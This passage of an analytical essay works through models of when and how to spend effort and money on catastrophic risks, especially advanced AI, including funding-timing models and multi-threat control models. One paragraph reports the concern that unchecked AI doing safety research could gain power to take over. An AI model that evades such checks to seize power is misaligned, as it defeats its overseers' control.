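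- **Foresight**, $n_E/n_L$. Nearsightedness makes work done now less useful, but the loss is smaller if AI arrives soon. The median of five estimates was 1.5.
- **Crowdedness**, $r_L/r_E$. The late problem will receive more work in total, since more people will have more years to work on it. The median of five estimates was 10.

The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem is about three times as valuable, even though that problem will probably never arise.

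This calculation assumes that work done today does not attract any later work. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, that the total work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Raising the total by 1 percent today would then leave it 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1 percent adds the same chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the value of a unit of work depends only on the probability of the problem and how much work it has already received. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Under this assumption, a unit of work on the early problem is worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as a unit on the late problem, which makes work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable.

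Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two calculations, and notes that the second probably favours late work too much because it assumes growth that never levels off. Multiplying the ratios in the direct calculation gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each and 153 with the highest. Another reason to suspect that too few people prepare for early arrival is that someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1 percent chance will almost always look foolish afterwards.

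### How newer forecasts change the comparison

Forecasts of the time until advanced AI arrives have shortened a great deal since 2015. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, reports the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and his forecast implies a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after and 24 percent at any later date. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years.

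The next table changes only the relative probability and keeps the other medians from 2015. Every date after the cut-off counts as late.

| Forecast and cut-off | $p_E/p_L$ | Direct value of work | If work attracts later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 median, within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, within five years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Kokotajlo, by January 2029 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Ord, by 2038 | 1.0 | 15 | 3.0 |
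| Kokotajlo, by January 2037 | 3.2 | 48 | 9.5 |

The last row is the closest to the original cut-off of 2035. On Kokotajlo's forecast, arrival by about then is now three times as likely as later arrival, up from a fifth as likely, and both calculations favour preparing for early arrival. But a planner in 2026 would probably choose an earlier cut-off, because work that takes five years to have an effect already has to be treated separately from work that takes one. With a cut-off in 2029 or 2031, the results are much closer to those of 2015. Direct work should still aim mainly at early arrival, while work that attracts more work is about equally valuable for early and late arrival.

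The other medians may have changed too. A crowdedness ratio of 10 is still plausible with a closer cut-off, because if effort grows by 20 percent a year, the next five years will bring 7.4 times this year's effort and the next fifteen will bring 72 times. But existing work may already lean towards early arrival. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for it, while the people who work professionally on making advanced AI go well already hedge strongly and may even be betting on it. In the row for January 2029, the direct calculation no longer favours early work if the late problem will receive less than about 1.7 times as much total work as the early one.

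### Building capacity before doing direct work

A planner who expects a dangerous technology to arrive late can build up resources before working on the danger itself. Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour recommends this order. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that the danger came from elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Direct research done now might therefore be worth less than a tenth as much as direct research done later.

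Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a mistaken strategy does more good the sooner it is done. Training and better organisation improve all the work that people do afterwards. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggests that an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Money, political influence and supporters also keep their value when the threat changes, because people can redirect them.

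Ord makes an exception for research that must happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Some early research may also be needed to find out whether a risk is real, or to persuade academics and donors to take it seriously. In a note added later, he accepts Cotton-Barratt's point that early direct work hedges against early arrival.

The essay relied on surveys with median dates of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years for the movement to grow. A movement that grows 10 percent a year becomes 17 times as large in 30 years but only 1.6 times as large in five. Compounding therefore cannot justify neglecting direct work if human-level AI may arrive within five years.

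Slow projects can still be worth starting. In 2026, Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have without that deadline. He guessed that if a person's best project takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best choice about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Founding a research field is another slow project that can be worth starting, and *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* adds that postponing work for late scenarios can itself have downsides.

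### Investing first and spending later

Money can grow without any recruitment. Consider a funder who lives for ever, earns a safe return on funds *M*, and wants humanity to survive as long as possible. Spending at rate *x* lowers the hazard rate $\lambda(x)$, but only while the spending continues. Let $L(M)$ be humanity's expected remaining lifetime when the funder spends optimally. The first dollar spent now adds $-\lambda'(0)L(M)$ to that lifetime, and a dollar saved adds $L'(M)$. The funder should therefore spend nothing as long as

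$$-\lambda'(0)\,L(M)<L'(M).$$

In the model, a funder with little money should spend nothing until its funds reach a threshold, because extra funds are very valuable later and the expected lifetime at stake is still short. After that, spending begins and in the long run rises by a roughly constant amount each year. The model favours waiting too much because it assumes that protection ends when spending does. Safety knowledge lasts after spending stops, which is a reason to fund it early.

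Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, include that lasting benefit. Their model, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, follows a single funder who wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well. In a simplified form,

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=rM-x,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=x^{\eta},$$

and the funder chooses spending to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{p(t)\,e^{-\rho t}}{1+e^{-k(S-D)}}\,dt.$$

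Funds grow at rate *r*, and spending adds to safety knowledge *S* with diminishing returns ($\eta < 1$). AGI arrives at time *t* with probability $p(t)$, and the rate $\rho$ discounts for other disasters that would make the work useless. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in *S*, where *D* sets the difficulty and *k* the steepness. In the full model, the funder also buys influence over AI developers, which fades and becomes more expensive as competition grows.

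The baseline assumes 4 billion dollars in starting funds, which grow by 20 percent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 percent. It also assumes that doubling research spending produces 23 percent more research. Cook supplied the inputs after thinking about each for at least five minutes, and in some cases for only five. The table gives the approximate average share of capital to spend each year up to 2030.

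| Chance of success if AGI arrived at once | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The article's figures for the hard case vary by a few points from passage to passage. Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders were spending 3 percent or less at the time, which is below every rate in the table. With medium difficulty and a median of 2030, the optimal schedule scores at least 39 percent higher on the funder's objective than spending a constant 4 percent a year. In the hard case with a median of 2050, it scores only about 1.6 percent higher.

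The hard case has both the highest and the lowest spending rates because its S-shaped curve is flat at the bottom, where a little more research barely changes the chance of success. The funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part in time if AGI is near, but can save until there is enough money to get there if AGI is far away. A funder who starts with a tenth of the money also does better to save at first.

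Uncertainty about the inputs lowers the recommended spending rates considerably. When Cook replaced the single values with ranges, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. With one change of rate allowed, the best plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These results come from a small number of simulations and allow for a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is close, after which the funder can spend some of the remaining money quickly. In the main model, being able to spend a tenth of the remaining money over six months raises the funder's objective by 36 percent. Surprisingly, it also makes it optimal to spend more before the alarm.

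Saving can be right even if AGI will probably arrive soon. In one example, the chance of success is 0.1 percent now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation. The discount rate is only 0.5 percent, and research can largely replace influence. The funder then gives up on scenarios where AGI arrives early and saves for those where it arrives later.

The discount rate also matters in less extreme cases, because a higher rate favours spending sooner. A reader in the EA Forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* considered the baseline rate of 2 percent much too high, and was puzzled that direct spending in a companion model peaks after the most likely AGI arrival date. Cook and Corlouer attribute the late peak to the funder's resources still growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling.

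Their objective gives no value to money left over after AGI arrives. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, by contrast, the funder aims to do as much good as possible with that money. The money is worth nothing if humanity goes extinct, so the funder still has to pay for enough research before AGI arrives.

Saved money can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the available funds included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, and his company FTX collapsed the month after they published. Their main model has other gaps that could matter more. It does not directly include research by outsiders, allow spending to delay AGI, or automatically make safety research cheaper as AI progresses.

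### Saving money for research by AI

If AI will soon do safety research much more cheaply than people can, a funder could invest now and hire the AI later. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a conversation between the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, makes this case for large donors. Donors who foresee an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing. AI workers would also remove the hiring limits that make organisations slow to grow, and donors could direct these workers to neglected work in fields such as biodefence and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

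The argument can be written as a condition. Suppose that invested money grows by a factor *G*, that a dollar will buy *A* times as much research as it does now, and that the donor has a chance *q* of still being able to use the money well. The marginal value of research meanwhile falls by a factor *C*, as other people do more of it. Waiting is better if

$$\frac{q\,G\,A}{C}>1.$$

With *G* and *A* both equal to 10 and *q* equal to one half, waiting is better unless *C* exceeds 50.

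Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that *C* will be enormous, because other future donors already hold shares in AI companies. In its example, 1 billion dollars given this year provides half of all funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, everyone else's shares will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's 10 billion will be 1% of an annual total of 1 trillion. Suppose each period has its own problems and logarithmic returns. Total funding grows by a factor of 500, so *C* is 500 times *A*. Cheaper research then gives the donor no advantage, since it helps every other donor equally, and waiting is about a hundred times worse than giving now.

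The answer reverses if all research counts towards a single problem that nobody needs to solve until after the intelligence explosion. A unit of research is then worth the same whenever someone does it, so *C* equals 1 and waiting is 50 times better. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether later research by AI can replace research done now.

Some of the most important safety work probably cannot wait until AI can do it. People have to establish that AI systems are safe enough to do safety research before relying on their results. Ajeya Cotra, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI increasingly in their own safety work. Checking everything the AI produces slows progress, but leaving its work unchecked may give it the power to take over. Later research also cannot help if it arrives after the danger. *Will we get automated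 alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on AI capabilities will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer measures of success and depends less on new ideas. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the similar possibility that AI will automate science in general too late in an intelligence explosion to leave enough time for alignment.

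Even a favourable case may yield less than the expected fall in price suggests. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines one year in which AI triples the pace of research and another in which AI makes it ten times faster. Those two years would produce 11 extra years of progress. Greenblatt expects delays and other difficulties to remove about half of that gain, leaving roughly six years. He calls this scenario quite optimistic. Work now on research tools and ways of checking AI's results could reduce those losses.

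Other preparations also need calendar time. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that advocacy groups need years to earn policymakers' trust, and argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. Donors also learn what works by giving. MacAskill himself worries that large-scale philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

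Manifund raises a different objection to waiting until AI can run a foundation. By then, people may already have lost much of their influence. AI can already do many useful tasks, so donors can pay for its help while humans still have some control. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* also argues for spending early, based on the expectation that AGI is near. It calls for $1 billion to $50 billion a year for AI safety over the next two to three years, with much larger grants for automated research.

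Investing in AI may also do harm if it speeds up the technology's development, an objection raised in the online debate over *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The donor's higher return would then come with extra risk. A donor could avoid this by holding other assets, but would probably have to accept a smaller *G*.

The two sides agree that donors should give something now. According to Manifund, MacAskill suggests in a draft that a large donor might give 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30 to 50 percent. Spread evenly from August 2026, these amounts come to about 1.5 percent and 9 to 15 percent a year. Both rates are below the 25 to 35 percent of capital in Cook and Corlouer's cases with a median arrival of 2030, and MacAskill's is also below the best constant rate in their simulations with uncertain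 inputs.

MacAskill thinks the best use of money is often to spend it now on things that will let donors give more, and more effectively, during the intelligence explosion. This is close to Ord's advice to build capacity first. Manifund partly agrees but sees little difference between such spending and ordinary grants, since a grant that starts an organisation today also creates somewhere to give in a few years. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill estimates that good opportunities available now could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far more than a small donor could give.

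## Dividing effort among several risks as they change

A planner facing a single risk has to decide how much to spend before it arrives. If there are several risks, the planner also has to choose the order in which to work on them, because time and money spent on one are no longer available for another that may arrive sooner.

### Two risks with different arrival dates

Suppose, with invented figures, that one technology becomes dangerous at the end of a first period and another at the end of a second. With no effort, one has an exposure of 3 percent and the other 10 percent. The planner has 10 units of effort in each period and cannot move units between periods. Effort accumulates, so the exposure to technology *i* is

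$$R_i = r_i\,e^{-0.1E_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the exposure with no effort and $E_i$ is all the effort spent on the technology before its danger arrives. The weights are equal.

If the smaller risk arrives first, the planner spends *x* units on it and the rest on the larger one. The total exposure is

$$3e^{-0.1x}+10e^{-0.1(20-x)},$$

which is lowest when *x* is about 4.0. The other 6 units of the first period go to a danger that is still a whole period away.

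| Arrives first | Schedule | Smaller risk | Larger risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Best: 4 units on the smaller, then 16 on the larger, starting in period one | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Smaller | Each period's units on the next risk to arrive | 1.1% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Larger | Best: each period's units on the next risk to arrive | 1.1% | 3.7% | 4.8% |

Addressing only the current risk is the best available policy when the larger risk comes first, but when the smaller risk comes first, it leaves 0.8 points of exposure that better timing would have removed.

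A static model with 20 units would give 4 to the smaller risk and 16 to the larger in both cases, as it did for pathogens and AI in the three-technology example. If the smaller risk arrives first, these totals are right, but the model does not show that work on the larger risk has to start early. If the larger risk arrives first, it cannot receive 16 units, because only 10 are available before it arrives. With equal budgets in each period and equally effective work, the static totals are feasible only if the first risk to arrive is no larger than the second.

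The shadow price of effort is the exposure that one more unit would remove. When the smaller risk comes first, it is about 0.20 percentage points in either period. When the larger comes first, it is 0.37 points in the first period and 0.11 in the second. With the larger risk first, a planner who could move one unit of effort from the second period to the first would lower total exposure from 4.78 to 4.55 percent. So a funder with a large endowment has an advantage over one that receives the same total income evenly over the years.

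The example adds the two exposures, which ignores the small chance that the world does not survive the first danger. Accounting for that chance lowers the minimum total risk from 4.03 to 3.99 percent. The best division of effort stays the same because it leaves the two risks equal.

### Stocks and shadow prices

Real risks rarely arrive on a single date. A more general model gives each technology a stock $X_i$, which may measure danger, such as the size of an arsenal, or protection, such as accumulated safety knowledge. Effort changes the stock, and the stock determines the hazard rate:

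$$\frac{dX_i}{dt}=g_i(X_i,e_i),\qquad \lambda_i=h_i(X_i).$$

If any of the catastrophes would end the world, and the planner cares only about survival to date *T*, the problem is to minimise the cumulative hazard

$$H=\int_0^T\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i(X_i)\,dt$$

without spending more than the budget at any time. In the two-period example, the stocks are the accumulated efforts, and each hazard is concentrated at one date.

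There are two standard ways to solve such problems. The first, optimal control, assigns each stock a shadow price, which is how much one more unit at that moment would improve the final result. At each date, the planner puts effort where the resulting change in the stock, multiplied by its shadow price, is largest. Shadow prices change over time because a unit of protection is worth less when there is less danger left to reduce.

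Gan's model has an especially simple price. Safety knowledge *S* multiplies all later hazard by $e^{-S}$, so raising *S* by 0.01 removes about 1 percent of the hazard still to come. The shadow price of knowledge at time *t* is therefore the hazard still ahead,

$$A(t)=\int_t^T\lambda(v)\,dv.$$

An extra 0.01 of knowledge is worth 0.012 when the remaining cumulative hazard is 1.2, and 0.003 once the hazard has fallen to 0.3. In Gan's baseline, the danger ends when development is complete, so the value of additional knowledge then falls to zero. If some danger continues afterwards, the value of a unit of knowledge at completion equals the remaining hazard.

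The second method, dynamic programming, works backwards. The planner first finds the best action in the last period for every level the stocks might have reached. The resulting values make it possible to solve the period before, and so on back to the present. In symbols, the lowest hazard obtainable from period *t* onwards is

$$V_t(X)=\min_{e}\big\{H_t(X,e)+V_{t+1}(X')\big\},$$

where $H_t$ is the hazard during the period and $X'$ the stocks that the effort leaves for the next one. This is a form of the Bellman equation.

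In the two-period example with the smaller risk first, the second period's whole budget goes to the larger risk. That leaves 3.7 percent exposure to the larger risk if it has received no earlier work, 2.0 percent if it has received 6 units and 1.4 percent if it has received 10. The same choices leave 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0 percent exposure to the smaller risk. Total exposure is therefore 4.8, 4.0 or 4.4 percent, so 6 units of earlier work is the best of the three choices.

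### Why many technologies make the problem hard

Optimal control solves for a single path, so each extra technology adds only two variables, a stock and its marginal value. But its conditions can also hold on paths that are not optimal, and a single path is not enough if the planner expects surprises. Dynamic programming produces a plan for every situation, including those that follow an accident or a discovery, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of technologies. With 20 possible levels for each stock, three technologies have 8,000 combinations and ten have about 10 trillion.

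A study of climate change shows how much computation this can take. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek used dynamic programming in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* to find the best response to five possible irreversible changes, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. For a single set of assumptions, they solved the problem at 312.5 million points, which took about three hours on 10,560 processor cores, or roughly three and a half years of work for one core. The number of points corresponds to five levels for each of ten continuous variables, repeated for the 32 combinations of changes that have or have not begun. On the same grid, a sixth tipping point would multiply the number of points by ten.

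Newer methods avoid a full grid. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes one that estimates the value function from a sample of points and can handle up to 500 continuous variables. Neural networks can also approximate the solution. In *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, however, Peng and Guo (2026) warn that training a network does not guarantee the best answer, so they test their method on problems with known solutions.

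Another possibility is to split the problem into parts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if each variable depends directly on only a few others, the computation needed for a solution can depend on the number of those links instead of the total number of variables. Technologies linked only by a shared budget suit this approach, and a common price on effort can then coordinate their separate plans, as in the static model. Splitting works less well when the hazards are large, because the value of surviving one danger then depends heavily on the others.

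### A model with several recurring catastrophes

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the planner makes one permanent choice about each catastrophe. Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, a draft of their 2017 article, let the planner adjust effort continuously. Each threat has its own stock of pollution $P_i$. With emissions written as $m_i$ and effort as $e_i$, the model is

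$$\frac{dP_i}{dt}=m_i-e_i-\delta_iP_i,\qquad h_i=\alpha_iP_i,\qquad c=1-\sum_i e_i.$$

Society has an income of 1 a year and consumes whatever it does not spend on mitigation. Emissions add $m_i$ to the stock each year if there is no mitigation, and a fraction $\delta_i$ of the stock decays naturally each year, so without mitigation the stock settles at $m_i/\delta_i$. The hazard rate is proportional to the stock.

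Catastrophes can recur. Each one permanently reduces the value of a unit of consumption to $1/\theta_i$ of what it was before. The utility of consuming *c* is −1/*c* before the first event, and the planner discounts future utility at rate $\rho$. The danger of each pollutant depends on its damage parameter,

$$D_i=\alpha_i(\theta_i-1),$$

which combines the effect of pollution on the hazard with the harm done by each event.

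Since every event multiplies all later losses, expected losses grow over time at the rate $\sum_jD_jP_j$. This growth partly cancels the discounting. The effective discount rate is

$$R=\rho-\sum_jD_jP_j,$$

and it has to stay above zero. Otherwise expected losses would grow at least as fast as the planner discounts them, and their total would be infinite.

In the long run, the optimal stocks settle at constant levels. Tsur and Zemel's condition for a threat that the planner partly reduces can be rearranged as

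$$\frac{1}{c^2}=\frac{D_i}{c\,R\,(R+\delta_i)}.$$

The left side is the utility lost by giving up one more unit of consumption. The right side is the shadow price of pollution, which is the harm one more unit of pollution is expected to cause before it decays. This is again the rule of equal marginal returns, with future effects included in the return.

The same comparison determines whether the planner eliminates a threat or ignores it. If the right side is still at least as large as the left when the stock is zero, the planner eliminates the threat. If the right side is no larger than the left even when the stock has reached its maximum, the planner ignores the threat. For a single threat, the condition for elimination is

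$$(1-m)D\ge\rho(\rho+\delta).$$

A planner who discounts the future more heavily, or whose pollutant decays faster, is therefore less likely to eliminate the threat.

Tsur and Zemel's examples use a discount rate of 3 percent, a decay rate of 1 percent and emissions of 0.5. With one threat, the planner eliminates it if *D* is at least 0.0024 and ignores it if *D* is below about 0.00033. Suppose each event halves the value of consumption and *D* is 0.001. Without effort, the stock would reach 50 and the hazard would reach 5 percent a year. The optimal policy spends 40 percent of income, which holds the stock at 10 and the hazard at 1 percent. Spending is this high because the example assumes that preventing all emissions takes half of income. The parameters are illustrative.

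### Adding a more damaging threat

In their example with unequal threats, Tsur and Zemel add a second pollutant whose damage parameter is 0.01, ten times the first pollutant's 0.001. The long-run results are as follows, with effort and consumption as shares of income.

| | First threat alone | Second threat alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on the first | 0.4 | – | 0.3 |
| Effort on the second | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
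| Consumption | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First stock | 10 | – | 20 |
| Second stock | – | 0 | 0 |

The planner eliminates the second threat and reduces effort on the first, whose stock and hazard double. In the long run, the second threat poses no danger, so it affects the first only through the income needed to keep the second at zero. If the planner still spent 0.4 on the first threat, consumption would be only 0.1, and a little more effort would lose six times as much utility as it saved. At an effort of 0.3, the loss and the saving are equal.

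The order in which the threats appear does not affect this long-run result. A planner who already spends half of income on the second pollutant when the first appears continues to do so, and spends another 0.3 of income on the first.

The planner would never partly reduce both of these threats, because they have different damage parameters but the same decay rate. The condition for partial reduction has the same *c*, *R* and $\delta$ for both, so it cannot hold for both values of *D*. Both could receive partial effort only if the more damaging pollutant decayed more than ten times as fast as the other.

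These corner solutions arise because the model is linear. Each unit of effort prevents one unit of emissions, and each unit of pollution adds the same amount to the hazard. With two identical threats, only the total stock matters, so if *D* is 0.001 for both, devoting 0.4 to each is no better than devoting 0.5 to one and 0.3 to the other. If work on each threat had diminishing returns, as in the exponential examples, an even split would be better.

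### Why background risk can raise or lower effort

A second threat does not always draw effort away from the first. The next table shows how much effort a threat receives when it is alone and when there is a second, identical threat, with effort divided equally between the two. The rows for 0.001 and 0.01 are Tsur and Zemel's examples, and the others follow from their formula.

| Damage parameter | Effort on a single threat | Effort on each of two |
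|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.0005 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Tsur and Zemel explain this with two opposing effects. A second threat increases the total danger, which makes each reduction in hazard more valuable. But it also adds to the cost of mitigation, which leaves less to consume and makes further effort harder to bear.

At a damage parameter of 0.0005, the first effect is stronger. If each of two threats received the 0.21 that is optimal for one alone, consumption would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, and the effective discount rate would fall from about 1.5 percent to 0.1 percent, greatly increasing the weight on future losses. At 0.002, the planner already spends 0.49 on a single threat. Spending that much on each of two would leave only 0.03 to consume, so effort on each has to fall.

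In the first row, the planner spends nothing on a threat when it is the only one, but spends 17 percent of income on each when there are two. Assessing risks one at a time can therefore lead to too little effort as well as too much. Martin and Pindyck's hurdle rate mainly helps avoid too much effort.

### When a catastrophe can happen only once

Tsur and Zemel's model assumes that people survive each catastrophe and may face another. With extinction, other risks make the future less valuable, as in the survival formula, so the total hazard rate adds to the discount rate instead of reducing it. If each year of survival is equally valuable, removing one unit of a dangerous stock is worth an amount proportional to

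$$\frac{1}{(\rho+\lambda)(\rho+\lambda+\delta)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the hazard rate from all causes. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, the decay rate is 1 percent and the hazard is 1 percent a year. Adding a background extinction hazard of 2 percent a year reduces the value of removing a unit by 52 percent.

In *The management of fragile resources*, an earlier paper on a single stock, Tsur and Zemel (2015) find that effort is worthwhile only if it can lower the hazard. If the hazard is constant whatever the planner does, the best policy is to spend nothing on it, however large it is.

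In a numerical example from the same paper, the planner does nothing about a recurring catastrophe unless each event reduces utility by more than 11.2 units. The threshold is about 660 for one type of one-time catastrophe, after which society keeps its income but may never let pollution rise above the level at which the event occurred. This threshold is so much higher because the hazard reaches 20 percent a year if the planner does nothing, so the event would probably happen soon anyway. If the event instead permanently cuts consumption to 5 percent of income, some effort is worthwhile even without any further penalty. A model of a one-time catastrophe therefore has to specify what happens afterwards.

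When each of several catastrophes can happen only once, the model also has to track which have happened. Cai and colleagues do this for their five climate tipping points. Passing one usually weakens the case for cutting emissions, because that tipping point can no longer be prevented. But if the Greenland ice sheet starts to collapse, the hazard of a collapse in the Atlantic Ocean's circulation becomes 2.6 times as large. That second collapse would do the most damage, so the case for cutting emissions becomes stronger. A similar model of technological risks would need an estimate of, for example, how an engineered pandemic would change the chance of nuclear war.

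### From pollution to advancing technologies

Other changes are necessary because dangerous technologies do not accumulate and decay like pollution. A pollutant that decays by 1 percent a year takes about 69 years to halve once emissions stop, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen may not decay at all. If the decay rate $\delta$ is zero and emissions continue, a neglected stock grows without limit and never settles at a level the planner can safely ignore.

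A model of AI risk also needs at least two stocks, capability and safety knowledge, as in Gan's model, because safety research does not reduce capability the way mitigation reduces pollution. Tsur and Zemel note that their stock could represent medical knowledge instead of pollution, but their model still has only one stock per threat.

The pollution model also does not depend on the date, so a planner with the same stocks in 2030 and 2050 faces the same problem. For a single stock, the optimal level therefore moves in one direction until it settles. But a planner who expects a new technology in 2035 may need to increase effort before that date and reduce it afterwards, as the two-period example suggests. To allow for this, the model needs either the date or a forecast of technological progress as another variable. Its long-run solution may also come too late to be useful. *Prizes, Shared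 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, assumes that the danger ends when AI development reaches a specified level, so the planner's problem is getting through the period before that.

Finally, the hazard in Tsur and Zemel's model depends only on the size of the stock, which makes it a state risk. Technologies that advance in jumps also bring step risk. Like Gan's model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes both. If the jumps are sudden, the cumulative hazard can be written as

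$$H=\int_0^T h(F)\,e^{-S}\,dt+\sum_j \kappa_j\,e^{-S(t_j)},$$

where *F* is capability, $t_j$ is the date of jump *j*, and $\kappa_j$ is the step risk it would bring without any safety knowledge. Analysing only the long run would miss the second term, because once capability is constant there are no more jumps.

Safety research can reduce a step risk only if it is done before the jump that carries the risk. In one of that paper's examples, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Suppose there are three jumps, each with a step risk of 0.03. If the year of research is finished before the first jump, the three jumps together add 0.032 to the cumulative hazard. If it takes place between the first and second jumps, they add 0.052. If it comes after the third, they add the full 0.09, and the research can reduce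 only the remaining state risk.

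## Changing the speed of development instead of the amount of mitigation

A planner who wants safety research finished before a dangerous jump in technology can fund more research now or delay the jump. Delaying is a separate choice from how much to spend and how to divide it, because it changes how long the world spends at each level of technology.

### What slowing down changes

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan adds up the hazard over levels of capability instead of over months. Without any safety knowledge, cumulative hazard is

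$$H=\int_0^1 h(F)\,\frac{dt}{dF}\,dF+\int_0^1 k(F)\,dF,$$

where *F* runs from 0 at the start of development to 1 at the end, and $dt/dF$ is the time spent per unit of capability gained. The first integral is state risk and the second is step risk, so only the first depends on speed.

In an earlier example, state risk was 0.002 a month, step risk was 0.03 and development took a year, for a cumulative hazard of 0.054. Suppose the planner first pauses for a year to do safety research. If the research achieves nothing, the total rises to 0.078. If each month of research removes 2 percent of all later hazard, the total is 0.064, which is still worse than not pausing. At 5 percent a month, the total falls to 0.047.

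Gan's rule for such cases is that pausing development for a month is worthwhile if that month's research reduces future hazard by more than the hazard incurred during the pause. Here, each month of pause incurs a hazard of 0.002, and 0.054 remains ahead. Research must therefore reduce the remaining hazard by more than 0.002/0.054, or nearly 4 percent, each month, however long the pause lasts. This threshold rises as development proceeds because less hazard remains for research to reduce. Halfway through, when 0.027 remains, it is about 7 percent a month.

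### Why faster progress can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, for two reasons, that speeding up technology in general usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run.

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and humanity passes through every level once. Doubling the speed halves the time at each level and therefore halves the cumulative hazard. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so speeding up cannot make survival less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably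 end in disaster.

The second reason is wealth. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. The model for this is

$$C=xA,\qquad \lambda=\bar\lambda A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1.$$

Technology *A* is the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production processes or paying for pandemic detection. Better technology raises the hazard rate $\lambda$ if *x* stays the same. But because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, society could lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, doubling technology while consumption stays constant halves the hazard.

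A planner who maximises discounted utility makes no sacrifices for safety at first, so the hazard rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts making them and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution grows and then shrinks as a country develops.

The numerical example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows 2 percent a year, and $\eta$, the measure of risk aversion in Martin and Pindyck's model, is 1.5. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines slowly. The probability of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year advance in technology would remove a decade of hazard, about 0.011 in total, and raise the probability of survival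 by 0.7 percentage points.

This works only if technology grows fast enough. In the example, catastrophe is certain in the long run if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time, which is eventually slower than growth at any constant percentage rate. If $\eta$ is 1 or less, sacrifices for safety never grow quickly enough, and catastrophe is certain even if technology grows at a constant percentage rate.

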